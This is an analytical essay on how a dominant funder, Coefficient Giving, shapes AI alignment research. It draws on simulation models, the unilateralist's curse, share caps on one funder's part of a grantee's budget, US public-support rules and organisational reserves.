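| Explores nearby topics | 37.2% | 84% | about 53% |
| Explores distant topics | 29.8% | 62% | 41.1% |

The panels considered each applicant's record, and distant explorers fell behind even though Jin and colleagues set the simulation's explicit penalty for changing topic to zero in the runs they report. Communities made up mostly of distant explorers covered more topics at first, but so many of them ran out of money that communities of cautious explorers covered slightly more over the ten years. The gap averaged less than 0.02 per year on a scale from 0 to 1, so it is weak evidence for preferring cautious explorers. The more relevant finding here is that many distant explorers ran out of money, which suggests that a funder that wants exploration has to keep paying for it after early rejections.

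Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulated scientists who take advice from AI tools as they search a rugged map of possible solutions. When a tool gave everyone the same advice, it helped only if the problem split into fairly separate parts and scientists used the tool moderately. Otherwise, the group settled too early on similar solutions. Choosing at random among several good recommendations helped only with such separable problems, while advice tailored to each scientist's other choices helped more widely. Scientists can ignore advice more easily than a funding decision, so these results don't show what a dominant funder would do to a field.

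### How well the models fit alignment research

Avin's results strengthen the case for a dominant funder to reserve some of its money for competent work that its staff cannot confidently judge. How much to reserve, and whether to allocate it by lottery, depends on several differences between alignment research and Avin's model.

In Avin's model, a funding lottery explores widely because newcomers propose widely varied projects. If alignment researchers mostly propose work close to what Coefficient already funds, a lottery among their proposals would explore very little. Alignment has few researchers for the number of possible approaches, which makes exploration more valuable in the model. But there may be too few proposals for the choice of funding rule to matter much. If a funder can already afford nearly every competent proposal, it will gain more from finding people with different ideas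 than from choosing differently among its applicants.

In the model, a discovery in year 50 is also worth as much as one in year 1. If very powerful AI arrives within five years, the field may have time for only one or two rounds of grants. In the example with familiar and unfamiliar projects, two rounds were not enough for random choice to catch up. A deadline therefore strengthens the case for following the funder's best guess. A funder that expects the familiar approaches to fail might still reasonably fund a long shot.

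Coefficient's staff can probably judge a wider range of projects than the peer reviewers Avin describes. The staff talk to researchers at length and have funded quite different agendas. If they can also tell which of these agendas are promising, they have less need to award grants by lottery.

Alignment funders may never get the feedback that the funder in Avin's simulation gets, where every finished project adds a definite value to the total. Results on today's AI systems may not carry over to more capable ones, so nobody knows how well a funder's estimates correlate with the true values. If the funder's staff overrate agendas that produce measurable results, and those agendas matter less in the end, the correlation could even be negative. Then, from the first round, choosing the project with the highest estimate would be worse than choosing at random.

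The value of an approach can also change for reasons outside the field. Duede and Evans (2024), in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, describe how early successes with programs based on logical rules drew interest and funding away from neural networks for decades. Computers at the time also lacked the power, storage and data that neural networks needed, so funders had some reason to prefer rule-based programs. Better computers later gave neural networks the advantage. More capable AI systems could also make a neglected alignment agenda practical, but a funder could act on this quickly only if some people were still working on it. In Avin's simulation, a scientist who loses funding never returns, and the approach stays abandoned until someone else happens to propose it.

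## What a dominant funder can do that several small ones cannot

Small funders can sustain work on a neglected idea, but few could start a large laboratory or back dozens of new projects at once. Early in 2025, Open Philanthropy asked for proposals in 21 areas of technical safety (*A Call for AI Safety Research*, 2025). It expected to spend about $40 million over five months, nearly as much as it had given to all technical safety work in 2024, and could spend substantially more if it received enough good proposals.

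To apply, a researcher only had to send in 300 words. Staff aimed to reply within two weeks and reach a decision in about two months. Most grants were expected to be between $50,000 and $5 million, and they could fund anything from computing costs to a new research organization.

The money reached both earlier grantees and university researchers. Good Ventures lists $1.1 million from the call that went to Redwood for work with outside researchers. Granted AI, a site that lists grants, reproduces a university's notice that the computer scientist Huan Sun won two grants for work on misaligned AI systems. The call's total payout is harder to establish because Coefficient's $157 million for technical safety in 2025 also includes other grants.

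### Stars and daggers

Open Philanthropy's staff starred the eight of 21 areas that they were especially eager to fund, including tests of AI control and experiments on models that pretend to be aligned. They used a dagger to mark three areas with a high bar for funding: AI designs that are easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. Staff encouraged anyone choosing between areas to avoid those with a dagger and ideally pick one with a star.

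Publishing these preferences spared applicants some guesswork, and the high bar may have been sensible if the daggered areas attract many vague proposals that are slow to judge. But staff admitted that the list was biased toward areas their evaluators knew and was not meant to rank areas by importance. Researchers with ideas in the daggered areas could apply elsewhere, but no other funder had comparable sums.

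The markings also made the call less informative for Open Philanthropy, which described it as partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding. A shortage of daggered proposals could mean that researchers lacked ideas or that the dagger had discouraged applicants.

### The grant to Resolution

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving announced its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a nonprofit founded the month before. Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, leads Resolution. Its other founders came from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn. The founders want to combine mathematical theory with experiments, use AI to automate much of the research, and find principled reasons to trust an AI system before anyone builds it.

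According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution will get a base of $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation.

Small funders would have struggled to match Coefficient's commitment. The other grantmakers in the 2025 table gave slightly less than that in total that year, and they would all have had to agree. Even the pooled Alignment Project, which Irving's former team ran, came to only about $40 million, about a quarter of what Coefficient alone committed. One of the project's backers gave $7.5 million, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

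Resolution argued in its launch post that one large organization would achieve more than several small ones. If separate groups share ideas only every six months and superintelligence arrives in a few years, they will have few chances to build on each other's work. AI companies may also refuse to share their most advanced models with outsiders who lack strong security. If adequate security cost $5 million, for example, it would take half the budget of a $10 million laboratory but only 5 percent of a $100 million one. Resolution was raising money when it made this argument, but that doesn't invalidate its point about fixed costs.

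### Fewer renewals and one large decision

A large grant also gives researchers time to change direction before they have to ask for money again. In the renewal model's first example, with a funder share of 90 percent, the new agenda is better (1.3 a year against 1 for the old one), but the funder is more likely to renew the old one (0.9 against 0.5 for the new one). Suppose changing agendas brings a one-time loss of 0.1 and the next grant would cover three years.

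With one year of guaranteed money left, staying is worth 1 + 3(0.91) = 3.73 and pivoting is worth 1.3 + 3(0.715) − 0.1 = 3.345, so the laboratory keeps the worse agenda. With three years left, staying is worth 5.73 and pivoting 5.945, so it switches to the better one. Pivoting becomes worth more than staying at about two years and three months. The advantage of a long grant is probably larger than this calculation shows, because three years of work on the new agenda might produce results that change the funder's mind.

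This protection depends on the funder attaching no conditions about the research agenda. Resolution's $52 million is tied to hiring and computing needs rather than to a particular line of research, so it should not discourage Resolution from changing its agenda. The money could encourage Resolution to hire faster.

The drawback is that so much depends on one decision. If several funders made annual grants, a mistake about a laboratory would affect only one year and part of its budget. Coefficient, Resolution's only initial funder, committed slightly more in this one grant than it had given to all technical safety work in 2025. Resolution hopes to raise money from a mix of sources later, but if its methods work, it also wants at least ten times its original target of $100–150 million. Unless new donors appear, hardly anyone except Coefficient could supply that.

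Resolution expects to spread the money over several research areas, any of which might fail. Its research directors will have substantial freedom to direct their teams and hire, although they will all report to Irving. All of the research areas rely on automated research, and Resolution isn't confident that automation will work in time. If it doesn't, most of the areas will be set back together. Ten small grants to laboratories with different assumptions would be less vulnerable to that failure.

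Resolution also acknowledges that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by recruiting people who could have founded other groups. It plans to use some of the grant to support outside alignment research, which would give small projects another place to apply for funding. However, Coefficient would have chosen this second funder and would be providing the money for its grants.

Some of Resolution's interests were on the 2025 list. Estimating the probability of rare misbehavior was starred, and the theory of how models generalize was listed without a star. Agent foundations, another of its interests, was not listed. A researcher who dropped agent foundations in 2025 to fit the call might therefore have missed an opportunity a year later.

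### When it helps that one funder can refuse

Sometimes a funder does the most good by refusing to fund a project. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider projects that would affect everyone and that any one of several people could start alone. Even if all of these people want only the common good, they will estimate a project's value differently, and the most optimistic person decides whether it happens. Harmful projects therefore go ahead too often. Bostrom et al. call this the *unilateralist's curse*. One of their examples is the wealthy landowner who released rabbits in Australia in 1859, thinking that a few could do little harm.

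If each of *n* funders has the same probability *p* of wrongly backing a harmful project, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one backs it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Number of funders | Each errs 5% of the time | Each errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% |
| 20 | 64% | 88% |

If each project needs only one backer, a field with ten careful funders could still pay for most of the harmful projects proposed. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, one person misjudges a moderately harmful project about 16 percent of the time, and with four people the chance that at least one of them does is about 50 percent.

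A dominant funder can prevent a harmful project only when nobody else can afford it. It could stop a $50 million program by refusing to pay, but it could not stop someone from publishing a dangerous method, which costs almost nothing, or from raising $100,000 elsewhere. Many of the actions that worry people most are cheap, so whether they happen depends more on what researchers and small donors agree to than on Coefficient's budget.

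Putting one funder in charge also leaves that funder's mistakes uncorrected. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that only the tallest person may decide. The rule removes the group's bias toward acting but doesn't protect the group if that person has poor judgment. A majority vote does better in their calculations, as the two-of-three rule did in the earlier example with three funders.

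Funders who cannot hold a vote can each demand more of a project before backing it. In another example from the same paper, projects are worth zero on average, and people's errors in judging them are as large as the variation in their true values. Each member of a group of two should then act only on projects they rate at least 0.54 standard deviations above average, and each member of a group of four should require a full standard deviation. Every funder needs the discipline to keep to the higher threshold, and that discipline is easier to get from one organization than from twenty.

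Restraint is also less valuable when others can catch a mistake after the grant is made. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) gives the example of a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. He argues that the chemist should usually pass it on, because later tests are meant to catch the danger. He thinks the unilateralist's curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and that future AI is all three. However, a failed interpretability project would mostly waste money, because other researchers and AI companies can test the method before relying on it. Restraint matters more for work that might make AI systems more capable or spread dangerous knowledge.

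The anonymous policy worker who criticized Open Philanthropy conceded that some of the projects it blocked might have done harm, although blocking a project goes further than refusing to fund it. But being the dominant funder evidently doesn't guarantee restraint. Another critic, commenting on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, agreed that AI grantmaking needs care but cited Open Philanthropy's own past grant to OpenAI, which the commenter thought looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight.

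When any one person can veto a project, the unilateralist's curse works in reverse, so extra layers of approval stop more good agendas. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that discouraging people from acting alone would have helped historically, since mavericks began much of what people now see as progress. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, so anyone who wants to stop a project should point to a specific harm. That standard seems reasonable for a dominant funder too, especially because an applicant it rejects may have no other source of funding.

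### Experience and the cost of fundraising

Coefficient's staff have made hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and have seen the results of many of them. A funder that makes five grants a year would need decades to see as many results. But this experience is useful only if the results are informative, and results in long-term alignment theory may not be for years. Coefficient also advises other donors, who could use its knowledge without giving it control of their money.

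Dealing with one funder saves grantees a lot of time. Suppose a laboratory needs $5 million and each application takes 20 hours. One successful application to a large funder would be enough. If the laboratory instead needed ten grants of $500,000 and half its applications succeeded, it would have to write about 20, which would take 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Small funders could reduce this with shorter forms like the one in the 2025 call, but the laboratory's leaders would still have to keep ten funders informed.

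A large funder can also create organizations instead of waiting for applications. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* reports that funders get no promising applications for most of the activities they want to support, such as developing better specifications of how AI models should behave. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* called for people to start ambitious safety initiatives. A single funder that can promise to pay for a whole new organization can more easily persuade someone to leave a well-paid job at an AI company.

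A funder that starts a project itself will find the project harder to judge later. If its staff identified the gap, outlined the project and recruited the founder, they will be reluctant to conclude that the idea was poor. The founder would also have little reason to tell them so, particularly with no other source of money. An outside reviewer should probably assess such a project before the funder renews it.

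### Leaving a failing agenda sooner

Researchers who have spent years on a method have reasons to keep believing in it that a funder doesn't share. Suppose an agenda has an even chance of being sound and is tested once a year. A sound agenda fails the test half the time, and an unsound one fails 90 percent of the time. After two failures in a row, the chance that the agenda is sound is about 24 percent, and after four it is about 9 percent. A funder that withdraws when the chance falls below 25 percent would leave after two years, while researchers who continue until it falls below 10 percent would stay for four.

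If the agenda is unsound, stopping after two failed tests instead of four saves the funder two years, and it can pay the researchers to learn something else. But a sound agenda will fail its first two tests 25 percent of the time and its first four only about 6 percent of the time, so stopping after two also abandons more good work. When a dominant funder makes that mistake, most of the field may have to leave at once. Open Philanthropy has said it was slow to expand before 2025 partly because it was disappointed with earlier technical grants, which suggests that a funder can read too much into bad results.

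A large funder can leave an area quickly. Coefficient Giving stopped accepting applications to a call for work on AI and forecasting on February 7, 2026, and 18 days later announced that it was winding down its whole Forecasting Fund. It still assessed the proposals it had received, but expected to fund fewer than it had originally announced. Leaving quickly is useful if the area is no longer promising, but it harms applicants if only the funder's priorities have changed.

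To judge whether a funder was right to move a field, we would first want to know whether it wrote down in advance which results would make it leave, and whether those results occurred. It would also help if AI companies and other funders had independently reached the same conclusion. If the change closely followed a new officer's arrival or a donor's complaint, we would need stronger evidence from the research itself.

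If researchers leave an agenda because their funder did, and don't return to it when they later get unrestricted money, they probably agree that leaving was right, although some may have lost the skills or colleagues they would need to return. The best evidence on whether the funder was right would come from people who continued the old work with other funding. If they kept failing while the new agenda produced methods that AI developers adopted, the funder's decision would look good. Coefficient could make this comparison possible by paying one or two teams to continue whenever it leaves an agenda, and having outside reviewers judge their results.

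## Limits on one funder's share of a grantee's budget

Researchers could more easily continue an agenda that their main funder had abandoned if that funder had paid only part of their costs. A *share cap* limits the fraction of a grantee's budget that one funder may supply. A grantee can adopt a cap and turn down money above it, or a funder can adopt one and decline to offer more.

### The arithmetic of a cap

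Let *D* be the dominant funder's contribution, *O* the grantee's income from everyone else, and *c* the cap. The rule is

D ≤ c(D + O), which means D ≤ O × c/(1 − c)

If the funder gives as much as the cap allows, the total budget is O/(1 − c), where O is funding from all other sources and c is the funder's maximum share of the budget. Each outside dollar gained or lost then changes the total budget by more than a dollar.

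| Cap | Most the funder can give per outside dollar | Change in budget if outside income rises or falls by $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | $2.00 | $3 million |
| 50% | $1.00 | $2 million |
| One third | $0.50 | $1.5 million |
| 20% | $0.25 | $1.25 million |

Suppose a laboratory raises $3 million from other donors and its main funder is willing to give $7 million. Under a 50 percent cap, the funder can give only $3 million, so the budget is $6 million instead of $10 million. If the laboratory raises another $1 million from other donors, its budget rises to $8 million, but if it loses $1 million from them, its budget falls to $4 million. The cap doubles these gains and losses only when it limits what the funder gives. A funder that wanted to give $1 million would give that amount in all three cases.

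A 50 percent cap may also be too high to protect a laboratory's choice of agenda. In both original examples from the renewal model, a laboratory still picks the worse agenda when one funder provides half its income, but picks the better one when that share is a third.

In the model, the other income is secure, but a cap gives the outside donors influence too. Under a 50 percent cap, a donor who supplies a tenth of the budget can shrink it by a fifth by leaving, because the main funder must then cut its grant by the same amount. The laboratory therefore has reason to guess what that donor wants as well, though several donors are less likely than one to want the same thing.

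### Rules that funders and grantees use

GiveWell has the most explicit rule. In 2013 it decided to ask Good Ventures for at most 20 percent of its operating budget. By 2015, the project that became Open Philanthropy, which was the work Good Ventures most wanted, had grown from a small part of that budget to about half. GiveWell's *Change in our fundraising policy for the Open Philanthropy Project* (2015) then raised the overall cap to about 35 percent, with Good Ventures covering up to 50 percent of that project's costs and 20 percent of the costs of work on top charities.

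GiveWell has since returned to a limit of 20 percent of all operating expenses. According to its *What If We Have Extra?*, it applies that limit to every donor. GiveWell believes the limit helps keep its research independent and objective, and that a wider range of donors makes the organization more stable.

GiveWell accepts unrestricted gifts above the limit but passes the surplus to global health programs. Its operating budget in 2023 was $18.8 million, so one donor could cover about $3.8 million of it. If a donor gave $5 million, GiveWell would send the other $1.2 million to those programs. An alignment laboratory that does not make grants to outside researchers usually has no comparable use for a surplus, so it would have to turn the money down.

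The cap does not cover money GiveWell directs to other charities. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announced a commitment from Coefficient more than twice as large as all the grants GiveWell made in 2025. The cap can therefore protect researchers' salaries if one funder is displeased, even if much of the money those researchers influence still depends on that funder.

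Open Philanthropy was less strict. Karnofsky, then one of its leaders, said in an interview that staff felt nervous about supplying more than half of a group's budget but often did so, sometimes supplying as much as 95 percent. He thought a grantee with only one funder had too little accountability and too little freedom, because it would worry about losing everything if it annoyed that funder.

Open Philanthropy staff sometimes calculated a fair share instead. They estimated how much money in the field could go to a particular group and what fraction of it Open Philanthropy controlled, then paid that fraction of the group's budget, which was often about two thirds. This stops other donors from leaving the largest one to cover the whole budget, but it does little to limit that funder's dominance, because its allowed share rises with its share of the field's money.

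In October 2025 Coefficient Giving presented the limit as something its grantees wanted. Because many of them want only a minority of their money from one source, a dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give about a dollar more. That ratio fits a limit of 50 percent. If a group wanted at most a third of its money from Good Ventures, a dollar from another donor would allow only 50 cents more.

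Coefficient also said it had occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to find more donors. It said policy groups had a particular reason to do so, because their influence depends partly on who funds them. A right-of-center group, for example, benefits from identifiably right-of-center donors. Since Coefficient was seeking donors, it had an incentive to emphasize how much additional funding their money would bring in. Karnofsky had earlier estimated that each donated dollar would bring in less than one additional dollar.

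Coefficient Giving states a clearer rule for groups that raise money for cost-effective charities. In a 2026 call for proposals, it said it aimed to supply at most 50 percent of the operating funding of established groups, but would pay a larger share for newer ones. Melanie Basnak, who works on these grants, said the aim was to encourage varied funding and long-term sustainability. In practice, Coefficient's share was 70 to 100 percent for many newer grantees. Basnak thought that promising to be the sole or nearly sole funder of most groups "would be irresponsible", partly because renewals would take up too much of the program's own budget. Alignment laboratories would probably find a 50 percent cap harder to meet than these groups, which specialize in raising money.

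### A match that was supposed to end dependence

In August 2023 Open Philanthropy used donation matching to make two grantmaking funds less dependent on it: the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the effective altruism community. According to *EA Funds organisational update* (calebp, 2023), Open Philanthropy would replace its fixed grant with $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million per fund over six months. The two funds' chairs, who also worked for Open Philanthropy, would step down as chairs.

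Claire Zabel, who supervised both chairs at Open Philanthropy, wrote that the aim was to make the funds less dependent on Open Philanthropy's opinion of them while giving them time to find other supporters. The match excluded donors who gave the two funds a combined total of more than $5 million a year, or who seemed to give the wider field more than $20 million. Zabel worried that matching their gifts would make the funds more dependent on existing large donors.

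The announcement also contains some of the better evidence of anticipatory conformity, a remark that some of the funds' managers had wanted to give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than either calebp or the Open Philanthropy employee who evaluated the funds thought necessary. The remark supported the case for separation, but it also reflected poorly on calebp's colleagues.

The match worked for the Long-Term Future Fund, which by December 21 had raised the $1.75 million it needed to claim the full amount. Without extra fundraising, it had expected only $720,000 in donations over the six months. The EA Infrastructure Fund had reached only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million by the same date, and its staff did not expect to claim the rest before the deadline at the end of January.

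Although the match succeeded, it did not keep the Long-Term Future Fund's income at its earlier level. The fund made about $10 million in grants in 2022, but Manifund's table shows only $1.2 million for 2025. The end of Open Philanthropy's support may be one cause, but donations were already falling before the match.

### The public support test

US tax law's public support test works somewhat like a share cap. It divides charities into public charities and private foundations. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Decoding the Public Support Test* explains that private foundations get their money mainly from one or a few sources. The test is supposed to ensure that a public charity responds to the public and not just to a few donors.

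The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990) (2025)* set out a public support test for US charities funded mainly by gifts. At least a third of a charity's support over the current year and the previous four must come from government, the general public and other public charities. A gift from one person, company or private foundation counts as public support only up to 2 percent of the charity's total support over those five years, although the whole gift counts toward the total.

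In the agency's example, 2 percent of the charity's total support is $12,000, so the total is $600,000. XYZ Foundation gave $59,000, $3,000 and $18,000 in three separate years, or $80,000 in all. Only $12,000 of this counts as public support, and the other $68,000 is excess. Five other donors went over the limit, which brings the total excess to $127,000. If everything else qualifies, the charity has $473,000 of public support, or 79 percent of the total, and passes easily.

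If XYZ Foundation had given $480,000 of the $600,000 and the rest had come in small gifts, public support would be $132,000, or 22 percent. The charity would fail the one-third test but could still qualify under an alternative for charities with at least 10 percent public support. It would have to show from its "facts and circumstances" that it is publicly supported, for example because it continually seeks donations from the public and has a board that represents broad public interests. The IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* describes this route for a charity with 15 percent public support.

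One private foundation can therefore supply almost 69 percent of a charity's support under the main test, and 92 percent under the alternative, if all the rest counts as public support. Both limits are far looser than a 50 percent cap. The result also depends more on how many small donors a charity has than on whether one donor dominates. A laboratory that gets 68 percent of its money from a single foundation and the rest in small gifts passes the main test. If it instead gets 20 percent from each of five private foundations, it fails, because only 10 percent of its support counts as public.

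The result also depends on who formally pays. Grants from government bodies and other publicly supported charities are generally exempt from the 2 percent limit, though Public Counsel's *Public Support Test 2020* (2025) notes that the exemption does not cover money a donor earmarked for the recipient. Either the Good Ventures Foundation or a public charity may pay a grant that Coefficient recommends, so two laboratories could depend equally on the same program officer and get different results.

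A charity that fails both versions, and does not qualify in some other way, "tips" into private foundation status. Its donors may then get smaller tax deductions, and other private foundations must supervise their grants to it more closely. Tipping could therefore discourage the donors a charity needs to become less dependent on one funder.

A new charity has time to prepare for the public support test because it does not have to pass until its sixth year. Passing in one year also covers the next. A charity can exclude an "unusual grant" from the calculation, meaning a large and unexpected gift from a disinterested donor that would otherwise endanger its public charity status. A dominant funder's third renewal is unlikely to qualify because the charity would probably have expected it.

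### When the other half does not arrive

Coefficient could not have kept its share of every AI safety grantee's budget to 50 percent in 2025 without cutting its giving by more than $240 million. Even if the other grantmakers' entire $157 million had gone to those grantees, Coefficient could have given only the same amount. Manifund expects about $1 billion from Coefficient in 2026 and a combined $700 million from Longview, Macroscopic and the OpenAI Foundation, which would narrow the gap relative to Coefficient's giving.

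A cap would hurt small and unpopular groups most. Suppose a group needs at least $1 million a year to operate and can raise only $200,000 from funders other than its main one. A 50 percent cap would limit its budget to $400,000, so it would close even if its main funder thought the work was excellent. Established groups with famous supporters could easily meet the same cap.

In effect, a cap requires a second funder's approval. In the earlier three-funder example, each funder backs a good agenda with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability 0.2. If the dominant funder can pay only when at least one of the other two joins it, the probability of funding is 0.6 × 0.84 = 0.504 for a good agenda and 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072 for a bad one. The cap stops almost two thirds of the bad agendas that the dominant funder would have supported alone, but also about a sixth of the good ones. The loss would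 be greater for ambitious theoretical work, which few other funders can judge.

A cap can also leave donors waiting for one another to pay. Suppose a laboratory needs $4 million, and its work is worth $5 million to the dominant funder and $3 million to a foundation. If the foundation believes that the dominant funder will stop at $2 million, it has good reason to pay the other $2 million. But if the foundation gives nothing, the dominant funder would rather pay the whole $4 million than let the laboratory close, so a foundation that foresees this will wait.

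A cap on one funder's share of a grantee's budget works only if other donors believe the funder will enforce it, and every exception gives them a reason to doubt that. A funder that never makes exceptions will sometimes have to let a good laboratory close. Allowing a higher share only for new groups, and only until a published date, would keep most of the rule's credibility.

Good Ventures faced a related problem with GiveWell's top charities. If a large funder fills whatever gap remains, an outside dollar saves that funder a dollar and adds nothing to the charity's budget. If the large funder's grant is fixed, the outside dollar adds a dollar. Under a binding 50 percent cap it adds two, because the funder can then give another dollar. According to a later note on GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015), Good Ventures has set its own budget for these charities since 2016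 and no longer ties it to the size of their funding gaps.

Donors can also misread a partial grant. One donor told Basnak that people often assumed a group had little use for more money if Coefficient had not paid its full budget. Basnak replied that Coefficient assesses these groups at their full projected budgets, so a partial grant is not a sign of doubt. But Coefficient does not publish its assessments of individual grantees, so donors have to ask for them.

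Partial grants can draw money away from groups the dominant funder has not chosen. *How should large donors coordinate with small donors* argued that charities Good Ventures had identified but not fully funded were absorbing donations that might have helped riskier new charities. Similarly, if small funders in alignment research used all their money to match Coefficient's grants, they would have none left for the agendas Coefficient had refused, where a second opinion is most useful.

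### Several donors with one opinion

Suppose Good Ventures pays half of a laboratory's budget and three other donors pay the rest on Coefficient's advice. The laboratory meets a 50 percent cap, but it could lose all its funding if one Coefficient program officer lost confidence in it. *GiveWell and partial funding* made a similar objection when GiveWell recommended that Good Ventures pay only part of what GiveWell's top charities needed and leave the rest to other donors. The critique argued that if the split was meant to protect GiveWell's independence, it reflected the problem more than it solved it, because GiveWell was advising both the public and one large foundation. The critique proposed separating those two roles completely or telling the public that the recommendations came from what were in effect Good Ventures' staff.

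The US public support test treats gifts from a donor, the donor's spouse and companies they control as coming from one person. A cap on one funder's share could similarly count all the money that one adviser recommends as coming from a single funder. This would better protect a laboratory against one adviser's change of mind, but it would make the rest of its budget harder to raise.

A cap limits how much a laboratory loses directly when its dominant funder leaves. But donors who gave because the funder matched their gifts may leave too, since each dollar they give now adds only one dollar to the budget instead of two. Even if those donors stay, losing half the budget is serious, as Wild Animal Initiative's planned cuts to its research grants showed.

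The opposite problem arises when an outside donor leaves and the cap forces the funder to cut its own grant. The funder can soften this by applying the cap to five-year totals, as the public support test does with its threshold. Under a 50 percent cap, a laboratory that lost a one-time gift of $1 million would still lose $1 million of matching money, but it could spread that second loss over several years and look for a replacement in the meantime.

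## Reserves and other income that let an organization change course

When a funder's money stops, a laboratory can continue for as long as its savings cover the gap. Suppose it spends *C* a year, has a reserve of *R*, and gets a share *s* of its income from the funder that leaves. If its costs and other income stay the same, the reserve lasts

T = R/(sC) years

If a laboratory with yearly costs of $4 million and a reserve of $3 million loses a funder that provided 70 percent of its budget, it falls short by $2.8 million a year, and the reserve can cover that for about 13 months. If the funder had provided 30 percent, the shortfall would be $1.2 million a year and the reserve would last 30 months.

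A new agenda has to produce something that persuades another funder before the reserves run out. Redwood released its first AI control paper within about a year of turning away from interpretability, but its $36 million grant came almost two years after that. Thirteen months of reserves would have lasted until the paper came out. Even 30 months would have run out shortly before the large grant, though Redwood had other money in between. MIRI worked for about three years on the line of research that it declared largely a failure in 2020.

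The formula is also sensitive to what else happens when the funder leaves.

| What happens | Months left, 70% funder | Months left, 30% funder |
|---|---|---|
| Costs and other income stay the same | 13 | 30 |
| The laboratory cuts its costs by a quarter | 20 | 180 |
| It sets aside $1 million for closing down | 9 | 20 |
| Half of its other income disappears too | 11 | 14 |

The last row is the most worrying. If smaller donors also stop giving after the large one does, a laboratory that looked well protected has only three months longer than one that depended heavily on the large donor.

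A reserve also affects decisions before anyone has refused a grant. In the renewal model's first example, a laboratory that gets 90 percent of its income from one funder keeps the worse agenda because the funder prefers it. If savings could replace about 60 percent of the income at stake, the laboratory would do better to change agendas. With yearly costs of $4 million and one-year grants, it would need about $2.1 million in savings. But this calculation assumes that spending the reserve has no downside, when a laboratory that uses it up has no protection the next time.

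### Savings from earlier gifts

MIRI ran no fundraiser between 2019 and December 2025. MIRI (2024) attributes this to major gifts in 2020 and 2021 and to its decision to scale back alignment research while it reconsidered its strategy. Its yearly spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022. It could therefore give up a research program and later turn to policy and public communication without first finding a funder for the new work. Some of its reserves probably came from the dominant funder, since Open Philanthropy recommended its largest grant to MIRI in 2020.

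MIRI aims to keep two years of spending in reserve (MIRI, 2025). It expected to finish 2025 with $10 million and to spend about $8 million in 2026, so its reserves would last 15 months but fall $6 million short of the target. Forethought, a nonprofit that studies subjects such as AI-enabled coups, had funding only until mid-December 2026, according to its *2025 Fundraiser*.

Before its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI did not know whether its donors would accept its new strategy. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching money. Many earlier supporters stayed, and they supplied 62 percent of the donations. But the total covered only about five months of MIRI's planned spending. More than 70 percent of the donations arrived on or after December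 25, which would have made it hard to plan hiring around them.

Two donors then changed MIRI's position. An anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and Moskovitz gave $10 million, about three fifths of what MIRI raised during the fundraiser and the weeks after it. Moskovitz was evidently willing to support MIRI even though it had been on Habryka's 2024 list of unfundable groups.

Much of MIRI's reserve now comes from Dustin Moskovitz, one of the two donors behind Good Ventures, but a large gift gives MIRI more freedom than the same amount in yearly grants would. MIRI reported no conditions on the money, and its reserves roughly tripled, so it could probably operate for more than three years before needing his approval again.

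A promise of future grants offers less protection than reserves. Epoch AI's *Support Us* lists $22.7 million in general support from Coefficient for October 2026, almost exactly a third of the $68 million recommended for three years. If the rest is to come in yearly payments, Epoch can plan on it but cannot yet spend it. The risk of losing it may be small, because in the known cases from its 2024 withdrawal, Good Ventures let existing grants run to their end dates.

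Building a reserve without a large gift is slow. A laboratory that saves 10 percent of its $4 million budget each year needs seven years to save $2.8 million, enough to replace a funder that provides 70 percent of the budget for one year. Donors may also prefer to pay for new researchers rather than add to a reserve, or may take a large reserve as a sign that their money is not needed.

### Small donors and event income

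Lightcone has had much less financial security since it lost Good Ventures' support. It relies on private donations and on rent from Lighthaven, its conference venue in Berkeley. In its fundraising appeal for 2026, Lightcone estimated that Lighthaven had earned about $3.2 million in 2025 and cost about $3.6 million, including $1 million in mortgage interest. Event income covered most of the venue's costs but none of the $1.7 million spent on LessWrong and other projects. Lightcone also owed another $1 million in interest postponed from 2024, so it needed $3.1 million in donations for 2025, and it received about that much.

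When Lightcone Infrastructure published the appeal, it had less than a month's money in the bank. By the reserve formula, that left almost no time to try something its donors disliked. Lightcone needed about $2 million to continue as before and expected to close if it could not raise $1.4 million. Its donation page, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, later showed $1.46 million in gifts, though Lightcone also accepts gifts by other routes.

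Lightcone's donors don't all dislike the same things. One supporter valued only its venue, Lighthaven, and wanted it separated from LessWrong, while another admired LessWrong but thought new features might make it worse. Neither could dictate what Lightcone did. In 2025 Lightcone worked on the website for AI 2027, a widely read scenario about very powerful AI, and on one for a report about reforming the Democratic Party. A sole funder worried about controversy might well have objected to the second. One drawback of relying on many donors is the staff time that fundraising takes, and Lightcone's appeal alone ran to almost 15,000 words.

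People who rent a conference venue have little reason to care about their landlord's research, so event income is unusually free of conditions on the research agenda. It may still depend indirectly on the dominant funder, because many of Lighthaven's clients appear to be nonprofits in the same field. Those clients might hold fewer events if Coefficient cut their grants.

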